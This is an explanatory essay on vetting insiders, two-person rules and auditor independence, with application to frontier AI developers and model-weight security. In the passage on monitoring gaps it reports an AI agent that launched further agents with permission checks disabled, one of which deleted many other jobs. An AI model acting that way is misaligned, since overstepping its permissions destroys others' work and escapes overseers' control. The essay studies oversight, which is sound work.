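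Ames showed obvious warning signs. He drank heavily, drove a Jaguar and paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary below $70,000. A colleague reported his spending in 1989. The CIA started to look into his finances, but the investigator had other duties and made little progress. Ames had said the money was his Colombian wife's, and the agency didn't check this properly. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, more than four years after the colleague's report. The Senate intelligence committee investigated the case that year and criticised the CIA for tolerating his conduct for so long. Every stage of Shaw and Sellers's path was visible in the case, including the agency's poor response.

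The crucial evidence about Bruce Ivins was in medical files. Ivins studied anthrax at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the FBI concluded that he had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the case. A National Academies review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

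A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later read Ivins's sealed medical records with a court's permission. It concluded that his long history of mental illness and disturbing behaviour, including break-ins at the houses of a student sorority that obsessed him, should have kept him from getting a clearance. The panel was working backwards from the FBI's conclusion that he was guilty, which makes any history look more ominous. But the Army could have learned about this history without a better psychological test, because Ivins had signed forms that allowed it to see his records, and it didn't follow them up.

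Pre-employment screening could hardly have caught Linwei Ding. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). He removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In 2023 he founded a company in China that planned to train large AI models.

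The indictment describes how Ding got past Google's monitoring. He pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. On a few days in December 2023, while he was on a short trip to China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google office so that he seemed to be at work. Google questioned him that month about a later upload, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. The company did not search his past activity until it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then found the other uploads, evidence of which had been in its logs for over a year.

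In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Business Today (2026) reports that the seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. As far as the court could establish, his motive was to build a business, so a background check meant to find foreign spies would have looked for the wrong motive.

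### Can an employer measure honesty?

All three men would have said they were honest, so an employer might prefer to watch how candidates behave. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked several hundred university students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and record each result. Higher numbers earned more money. The researchers could not detect any single lie, but an honest total averages 147 and exceeds 173 only about once in a hundred attempts, so a very high total is strong evidence of cheating.

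The students who reported higher totals were more likely to want a government job. When the researchers gave the game to government nurses, those who appeared to cheat more were more likely to be absent from work without a valid reason, so results in the game were related to behaviour outside the laboratory. Questions about attitudes to corruption did not reliably predict which students wanted government work. Selecting the most able applicants would not have made the group more honest.

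Whether public service attracts more or less honest people depends on the country. Barfort and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, ran a similar study in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, and found that more honest students were more drawn to public service. Perhaps people who want to take bribes apply where they expect to receive them. An AI testing centre with a reputation for favours might likewise attract applicants who hope to trade them.

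The dice game would be hard to use for screening candidates. It reveals tendencies in a group, and many people who add a few points to their score would never sell a secret. Candidates would also behave better if a job depended on it. Personality tests have the same problem. Research links deliberate insider harm to traits such as narcissism and deceitfulness, but according to the forum post, applicants can mask these traits and screening for them is impractical.

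### What frontier developers publish about their own staff

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2024 that companies including Google and OpenAI had stepped up screening of staff and recruits because of fears about Chinese espionage. The companies publish little about what that screening involves. Anthropic has published more than most companies about which insiders it can stop.

Anthropic's current protections for model weights, which it calls ASL-3, do not cover "sophisticated insiders". Its February 2026 risk report defines these insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or who can ask for temporary access. The August 2026 risk report kept the exclusion, according to a post on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company therefore does not promise protection against the people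 best placed to steal the weights. A second employee must still approve their requests for access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make a large copy slower and easier to spot.

Until May 2025 Anthropic explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. It explained the wider exclusion in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons threats it had in mind involved many people getting hold of an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much.

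The second argument is weak for a theft that needs only one person. A thief who published the weights would give an unguarded model to anyone with the hardware to run it, and the company could not take it back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels and places the ability to stop insider threats at the third. Anthropic's own policy uses this scale. Anthropic does describe its gaps more openly than most companies, and it says that no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable attackers.

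In October 2024 Anthropic described non-binding plans for several clearance levels and an insider-threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks. The ten notable security controls in its February 2026 report don't include vetting. Anthropic may still vet staff, since its current policy refers to "regular-clearance" employees, which implies some sorting by trust, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) withholds details that could help an attacker.

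Anthropic's longer-term aim is much stricter. For AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that the whole industry be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It does not commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone.

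Monitoring of employees still has gaps. In one incident from the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster while nobody was logging the employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. An insider who wanted to do damage could have used the same gap and claimed it was a mistake.

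The problem also extends beyond staff to contractors. Roughly 50,000 people who rated and tested Anthropic's models for outside vendors had access to them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to rud.is, this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic's later review of the transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. In a separate incident, a few vendor contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

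### Interests, beliefs and the cost of suspicion

Better vetting would not have caught the head of the safety team who left out two test runs. She is loyal, sober and free of debt, and she would pass all 13 guidelines while keeping her shares in the company. The guidelines cover business interests abroad, which a foreign government could use as leverage, but not an ordinary stake in an American employer. A developer could add a review of shareholdings and family ties to its checks. That would reveal conflicts of interest, but the developer would still have to remove them, and it may have granted the shares itself.

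People who betray their employer out of sincere belief are even harder to detect. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about sixteen years because she objected to American policy in Latin America. She took almost no money, so her bank records would not have exposed her, and she passed a polygraph. She had also agreed to help Cuba before she joined the agency, which is less common among insiders than deciding to spy after being hired.

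Frontier developers employ people with strong and conflicting convictions about AI. Some think companies should publish their models' weights, and others think nobody should build such models at all. A commenter on the forum post suggests that these disagreements raise the base rate of insider threats. That may be true, but a company that screened out people with doubts would lose many of its best overseers, because people who think the technology is dangerous have good reason to look hard for danger.

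Security checks can also become a way to punish dissent. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. His past ties to communists were real, but the charges against him also cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The US government cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, because it judged the process unfair. A safety researcher who has embarrassed the chief executive might reasonably worry about what a search of her messages would turn up. Political loyalty tests for government posts raise a similar worry.

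An employer can reduce this danger by keeping managers out of investigations into people who have criticised them. It can give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals, as the US clearance system generally does. It can also write down in advance which behaviour counts as a warning sign, including copying restricted files but not arguing against a launch. These protections matter for security as well as fairness, because heavy monitoring damages trust and a false accusation may create the kind of grievance that vetting is meant to detect.

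Vetting also places more suspicion on people born abroad. US clearances are normally open only to citizens, but frontier AI depends heavily on people born elsewhere. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, slightly more of the leading AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degrees in China than in the United States. Suspicion based on origin also leads to mistakes. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. Its prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, over his alleged ties to China and dropped the case a year later.

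Supporters of closer checks reply that some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad through relatives. That risk is real, and an employee under such pressure needs somewhere to report it without losing their job. But a check based on nationality would have missed both Ames, who was born in Wisconsin, and Ivins, who was born in Ohio. Limits on access work regardless of a person's nationality or motive. An engineer without access to the weights can't sell them, and one who needs a colleague's approval has to deceive or recruit someone else first.

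## When does requiring a second person help?

A two-person rule can work even when the employer doesn't know which employee is dishonest. But two people can also fail together, and how often they do depends on what they have in common.

### Launch keys, bank vaults and system administrators

The US military doesn't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

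The crews who would launch Minuteman missiles work in pairs. When an order arrives, both officers have to agree that it is genuine by checking it against a sealed code, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre has to do the same before the missiles fly. The forces that guard Russia's nuclear weapons use three people, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004).

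Banks call their version dual control. One clerk enters a large payment and another releases it, or two managers each hold one of the two keys or codes needed to open the vault. This works well against a single thief on the staff, but less well when criminals threaten the employees involved. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

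The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule for its system administrators after a leak. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked for the agency as a system administrator, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents about its surveillance. System administrators keep computers running, so they can often read what is on them. Within weeks of the leak, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced the rule, and he later said he would cut the number of administrators by about 90 per cent.

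The NSA announced a two-person rule, but in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had only partly introduced two-person controls in its data centres and did not consistently lock its server racks. Trust between colleagues can also weaken such controls. According to a 2014 NSA memo, a civilian employee had let Snowden use his access without knowing what Snowden planned. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

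### How often two people fail together

Suppose each person fails with probability *p*. Let *r* now stand for the correlation between their failures (in Tirole's bargain, the same letter stood for an overseer's reasons to speak up). If *r* is 0, one person's failure tells you nothing about the other's. If *r* is 1, they always fail together. The chance that both fail is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

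The *p*² is the chance that two unrelated failures happen to coincide, and the rest comes from whatever the two people share. If each person fails 1 per cent of the time, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Chance that the second person fails if the first has | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 11% | about 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
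| 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

If each person fails 1 per cent of the time, even a correlation of 0.1 between their failures makes a joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if they were independent. The correlation also limits how much better staff can help. If careful hiring cut each person's failure rate to 0.1 per cent, joint failures would become a hundred times rarer for independent pairs, but only about 11 times rarer if *r* stayed at 0.1.

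Nobody has measured *r* for people who oversee AI, but several things would raise it. Two people with the same employer face the same deadlines, and both gain from a launch if they hold shares in the company. People who trained together tend to overlook the same things. Friends are slow to suspect each other. Two engineers who both believe that companies should publish their models' weights might agree to leak them.

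The formula also helps separate betrayal from biased judgement. Few people would betray their employer, so *p* is small, and two employees picked at random are unlikely to both be traitors. The danger is that a traitor finds or recruits a partner. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which insiders conspired with each other in about 10 per cent of the crimes. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

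Bias can make *p*, the chance that one reviewer errs, large. Suppose an honest safety researcher with a stake in the launch has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly leaving out the two disputed test runs. Requiring a second reviewer with the same error rate to agree to leave them out would cut the chance of that mistake to 16 per cent if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but only to 28 per cent, half the improvement, if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

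### Pairs who lie together

A partner can also make people less honest than they would be alone. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) tested this with pairs of students in Germany. Player A rolled a die in private and typed in a number. Player B saw that number, then also rolled a die in private and typed in a number. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. They played 20 rounds, and the experimenters paid them for one round picked at random.

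Honest pairs would have matched about 17 per cent of the time. The 20 pairs in the main version reported matches 81.5 per cent of the time, and half of the B players reported a match in every round. Students who rolled both dice themselves, for the same reward, reported matches 55 per cent of the time.

Weisel and Shalvi then paid player B €1 whatever the dice showed, and the share of matches fell to about 42 per cent. Paying player A this flat fee instead had nearly the same effect, even though only player B could complete the lie. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the two main versions with students in Britain, and doubling the stakes made no difference.

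Neither player had the job of checking the other, and their lies cost only the experimenters, so the game is a poor model of a guard or an auditor. It does suggest that two people who profit equally from the same result, such as two reviewers with shares in the same developer, are a weak check on each other. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions from experiments on joint lying. People lied more when their partners lied and as a task went on. They lied less when lying would hurt someone outside the group, which is a more hopeful sign for safety work.

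### Bribing two officials

Anti-corruption manuals often recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires two people to approve a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send money to an official, who could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favour. Returning the favour cost the official 4 units and earned the briber 16, while the public lost 24. These losses came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors without Borders.

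In some sessions two officials decided together. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if that didn't bring agreement, the honest choice took effect automatically. Corrupt deals succeeded 47 per cent of the time with two officials, compared with 25 per cent with one, even though either of the two could veto a deal. Two officials acting independently should have let through fewer deals than one. When the two had to split the bribe, the success rate was 42 per cent.

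Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out which choices would earn them the most money. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who took a bribe and did nothing could expect smaller bribes later. Pairs were more likely to see this and return the favour, which made them more reliable partners in corruption. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups in China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering and when taking bribes.

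However, a 2018 experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch found the opposite. Requiring two bribers to agree reduced bribery, and the two could not talk to each other. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested whether talking explained the difference. Her 177 participants played in groups of one firm and two officials, and a bribe worked only if both officials accepted it. Some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

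Each official accepted about half of the bribes, with or without the chat. But both accepted 25 per cent of the time when they couldn't talk and 41 per cent when they could. In terms of the formula, the chat left *p* almost unchanged and raised *r* from about 0 to nearly 0.6. The experiment comes from a student's seminar paper and used snacks as prizes, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they fit the larger experiments, and they suggest that having each reviewer record a verdict before discussing the case would be an easy precaution, even when the reviewers are honest.

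### Why more guards can mean less security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, told the Stanford News Service (2017) that insider threats in important national security organisations are "ubiquitous". After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites, but Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure.

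Adding guards raises the chance that one of them is a traitor. If one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, a force of 10 has a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a force of 100 has an almost 10 per cent chance. Guards may also relax because they expect a colleague to deal with any problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

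Indira Gandhi's death is an extreme example of the danger that guards themselves can pose. In 1984, after threats against the Indian prime minister, officials strengthened the security around her house. Two of her bodyguards killed her that October. One was a long-serving favourite, and the other had recently joined.

How much this matters is unclear. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards together are then 84 per cent effective, four are 76 per cent effective and six are useless. Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied that this result depends on how much each extra guard is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. If each one instead makes the others 5 per cent less effective than they were, total effectiveness rises to nearly 100 per cent and stays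 there for any force of ordinary size. He knew of no public data that could show which assumption is right. He also pointed out that a large force has enough people for a two-person rule, while a small one may not.

A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan (2008), *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. But a simulation depends on its assumptions too, so it can't replace evidence from real guards.

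Many people failed together in the American missile force, which relies on the two-person rule every day. In January 2014, an investigation into drug use led the Air Force to officers at Malmstrom who were sharing the answers to a monthly test. Within weeks, the Air Force had implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers in cheating or keeping silent about it. All of them worked under the Personnel Reliability Program. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders used the scores to help decide promotions, so many officers believed they needed 100. The Air Force later removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

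Almost half of the officers at the base were involved, because they shared a reason to cheat and a reluctance to report their friends. If each officer had had an independent 1 per cent chance of being involved, there would have been about two offenders. Shirking may explain part of the silence, since each officer could leave the reporting to somebody else. But nobody had added officers to the base, so the scandal doesn't show that extra people reduce security. The cheating didn't defeat the launch controls either, because an officer who had cheated on a test still couldn't launch a missile alone.

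Money can have the same effect as promotion. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that the company guarding the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee had for years warned its guards before mock attacks. The guards scored "outstanding", and the company earned $2.2 million in bonuses. Both the guards and the managers who were supposed to prepare them for a real attack looked better if the test went well.

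### Giving the second person the opposite goal

If shared interests raise *r*, opposed interests should lower it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why two people with opposite goals may also search harder for evidence than two neutral ones. Their argument applies to decisions that need evidence from both sides, when the investigators' pay depends on the decision and nobody can see how hard they search.

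Suppose a board can release an AI model, cancel it or postpone the decision. There may be strong evidence that the model is safe, strong evidence that it is dangerous, or both. An investigator who looks for one kind of evidence finds it 40 per cent of the time. The board releases the model if it receives only evidence of safety, cancels it if it receives only evidence of danger, and postpones if it receives both or neither.

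Suppose the board hires two neutral investigators, one for each kind of evidence, and pays both a bonus whenever it reaches a decision. The board decides 40 per cent of the time if only one investigator searches, and only 48 per cent of the time if both do, because their evidence sometimes cancels out. So the second investigator has little to gain from searching, and has a reason to hide any evidence that would prevent a decision.

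Now suppose one investigator earns the bonus only if the board releases the model, and the other only if the board cancels it. Each gets the bonus by finding evidence when the other does not. Searching raises the chance of a bonus from zero to 24 per cent, three times the neutral investigator's gain of 8 points. Each also has a reason to uncover what the other would like to hide.

This advantage depends partly on tying pay to decisions. If the board could pay directly for good evidence, it would have less need of advocates. *Partisan Advocates*, a later theoretical paper, extends the argument to contracts that pay for evidence and still finds that partisan experts cost less to hire than impartial ones. Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who can consult either a like-minded adviser, whose information may overlap with the leader's own, or a more biased adviser who knows something different.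 Neither choice is always better, so an adviser's value depends on what they know as well as on their interests.

All of this is theory, but the company valuations in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment hint that opposed biases can cancel out. Sellers' advisers set their private valuations too high and buyers' advisers set theirs too low, but the midpoint of the two averages was $13.7 million, close to the professors' $14 million. A second adviser to the seller would probably have repeated the first one's error. The experiment didn't test whether a judge who heard both sides would end up near the middle, and a judge might instead believe the better speaker.

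Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their own case. The arrangement therefore needs a neutral judge, and both sides need access to the same records, because a critic who sees only the launch team's summary can't do much.

### Model weights and release decisions

Protecting a model's weights is close to the problem that two-person rules were designed to solve. Nevo and colleagues, in their report for RAND, advise developers to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them. Limiting access matters because of Sagan's point about extra guards. If one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights, a group of 200 with access has an 18 per cent chance of including a thief, and a group of 20 has a 2 per cent chance.

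A second approver helps protect against a thief who remains after vetting. Anthropic already requires one for access to its weights. The approver can often check a simple fact, such as whether the engineer's current job needs the weights, and a wrong refusal may delay the work by an afternoon. The main risks are collusion and habit, since someone who approves forty routine requests a day may stop reading them. If 200 people have access and two are thieves, a thief who chooses the approver can choose the other thief, but a computer picking at random would select that person only 1 time in 199.

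Requiring a second person may not help with a decision to release a model, because two honest people can make the same mistake. A colleague who countersigned the safety team's report would have seen the same 23 per cent, and would not have known about the unopened overnight batch either. The second signature would have made the decision look safer without adding any information. The government official was potentially more useful than a colleague, because he worked for somebody else and had run his own test.

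A developer could get more from a second reviewer by choosing someone who doesn't gain from the launch and giving that person all the test records. It could also appoint a critic to make the best case against release, and let the board hear both sides.

Giving more people a veto also blocks more safe models. If two independent reviewers each wrongly block a safe model 10 per cent of the time, requiring both to approve will block 19 per cent of safe models. A wrongly delayed launch can cost millions of dollars, so managers will want reviewers who rarely object. The developer could reduce that pressure by giving the critic a right to be heard instead of a veto. An outside critic would have less in common with the launch team, but a critic whom the developer chooses and pays still has a reason to please it.

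## What happens when a company picks and pays its own auditor?

In most industries that use outside auditors, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no market that worked differently. The auditor and its rivals all have to please the company if they want more work. Frontier AI developers hire most of their outside evaluators in much the same way. Accountants, credit raters and aircraft inspectors have worked under this arrangement for decades, so there is more evidence from their fields about what goes wrong and which rules help.

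### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some of which its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran for his own profit. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts each year. A few weeks before the bankruptcy, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million.

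In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own staff's work.

Andersen's leaders knew that Enron was a risky client. They met to discuss it in February 2001, and an accountant's summary of the meeting mentions Fastow's conflicts of interest and his earnings from one of the partnerships. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks and kept the client, according to Fox News (2015). The next month, Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass, an Andersen accounting expert, had objected to some of Enron's methods.

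Andersen's chief executive later rejected the idea that the fees had made the firm less vigilant. Enron provided less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But it was one of the Houston office's most important clients, and David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, owed much of his standing in the firm to it. Losing a client may therefore hurt the partner in charge much more than it hurts the firm.

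The Enron case probably involved both biased judgement and betrayal. The people at the February meeting may have sincerely believed that the risks were manageable. But in the autumn, as official scrutiny of Enron grew, Andersen staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the staff knew they were doing wrong.

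### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

U.S. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers companies that sell shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, filled in the details. Five of the changes concern the auditor's independence:

- An auditor can't also keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, among other services. Auditors may still give tax advice.
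- A committee of directors, the audit committee, hires the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. Its members can't be managers or take consulting fees from the company. The committee must also approve any other service the auditor provides.
- Under the rules of the SEC (2003), the partners who lead or review an audit must hand it over after five years, and other senior partners on it after seven. The company can keep the same audit firm.
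- If someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs, a year must pass before the firm can audit that company again.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors. It visits the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory levy, so the firms it inspects can't threaten its budget.

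The audited company still pays the auditor. The audit committee is supposed to act for the shareholders, but it is part of the company's board and often relies on managers to tell it how the audit is going. Congress also considered, but did not adopt, a rule making companies change audit firms regularly. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of it.

Inspection is among the best supported of the five changes. Some foreign governments let the board inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States, while others refused. Lamoreaux (2016) compared the two groups in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, but this comparison is stronger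 than a before-and-after one, because much else changed in American accounting after Enron.

Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. From 2015 to 2017, people at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and used them to improve the files before the inspectors arrived. According to the SEC, one of the leaks came from a board employee who was looking for a job at KPMG. KPMG admitted the facts in 2019 and paid a $50 million fine.

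The board also depends on the government, since the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules. The board has proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In June 2026, its chair outlined plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August, the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). These changes may be sensible, but audit firms have strong reasons to lobby for a gentler inspector.

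### An experiment with polluting factories

The most direct test of who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

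But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

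- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

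The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also re-checked some of those plants without warning the auditors, to compare both groups' reports with independent readings.

The auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in a plant's smoke. The re-checks found that 59 per cent were over the limit. Most of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a false reading was unlikely to attract attention.

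| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the second row suggests that some auditors still made up figures. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

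The plants in the new system also polluted 28 per cent less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. Water pollution fell, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

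The way the regulator punished plants probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time when its own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the plant was less than 50 per cent over. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. The audits might have changed nothing if the regulator had never punished anyone.

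Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaner equipment, and that the benefits of lower pollution were about $7,300.

### Which part of the Gujarat reform worked?

The experiment introduced the four changes together because it had too few plants to test them separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy may have made a difference, because auditors in the new system reported sharply higher pollution as soon as it began in the second year, while reports for the other plants stayed about the same. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors became more careful after a re-check, but neither comparison was randomised.

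The parts also depend on each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable even with some re-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still have had to skip measurements. One who was paid generously but never re-checked could have kept the fee and invented the readings. In Tirole's terms, random assignment and central payment left plants with fewer favours to offer, while re-checks and pay for accuracy gave auditors more to lose by lying.

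The experiment lasted only two years, and the people who did the re-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. It is also mainly evidence about deliberate dishonesty. An auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows he is lying, and a surprise visit can expose him. Such a visit would do less to correct an honest auditor's self-serving bias, especially in work that depends on opinion rather than measurement.

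Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015, after the High Court approved it. The regulator's software now assigns auditors at random, so officials can't choose them either, and plants pay a fixed fee. But independent experts were still not re-checking readings on site in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funded the study, quotes a former official as saying the regulator took up only the practicable suggestions. The brief also suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have held back the re-checks. Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, looked at the Gujarat scheme but did not adopt it.

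In August 2025 India made random assignment of auditors a national rule for environmental audits. The rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also forbid auditors to check their own earlier work or to have a financial interest in the project. They leave fees to later guidelines. A separate clause lets a project's owner assign audits, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Nobody has shown that random assignment works as well without the re-checks.

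### Who should pay for a credit rating?

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970 they sold their ratings to investors. Then they began to charge the companies whose bonds they rate. One explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

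S&P gave higher ratings mainly to bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or that had weaker credit. The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, and S&P might have changed its methods for other reasons, but a general change of method would not obviously favour the bonds with the largest fees. The comparison is strong evidence that who pays can affect ratings, even when the same agency issues them.

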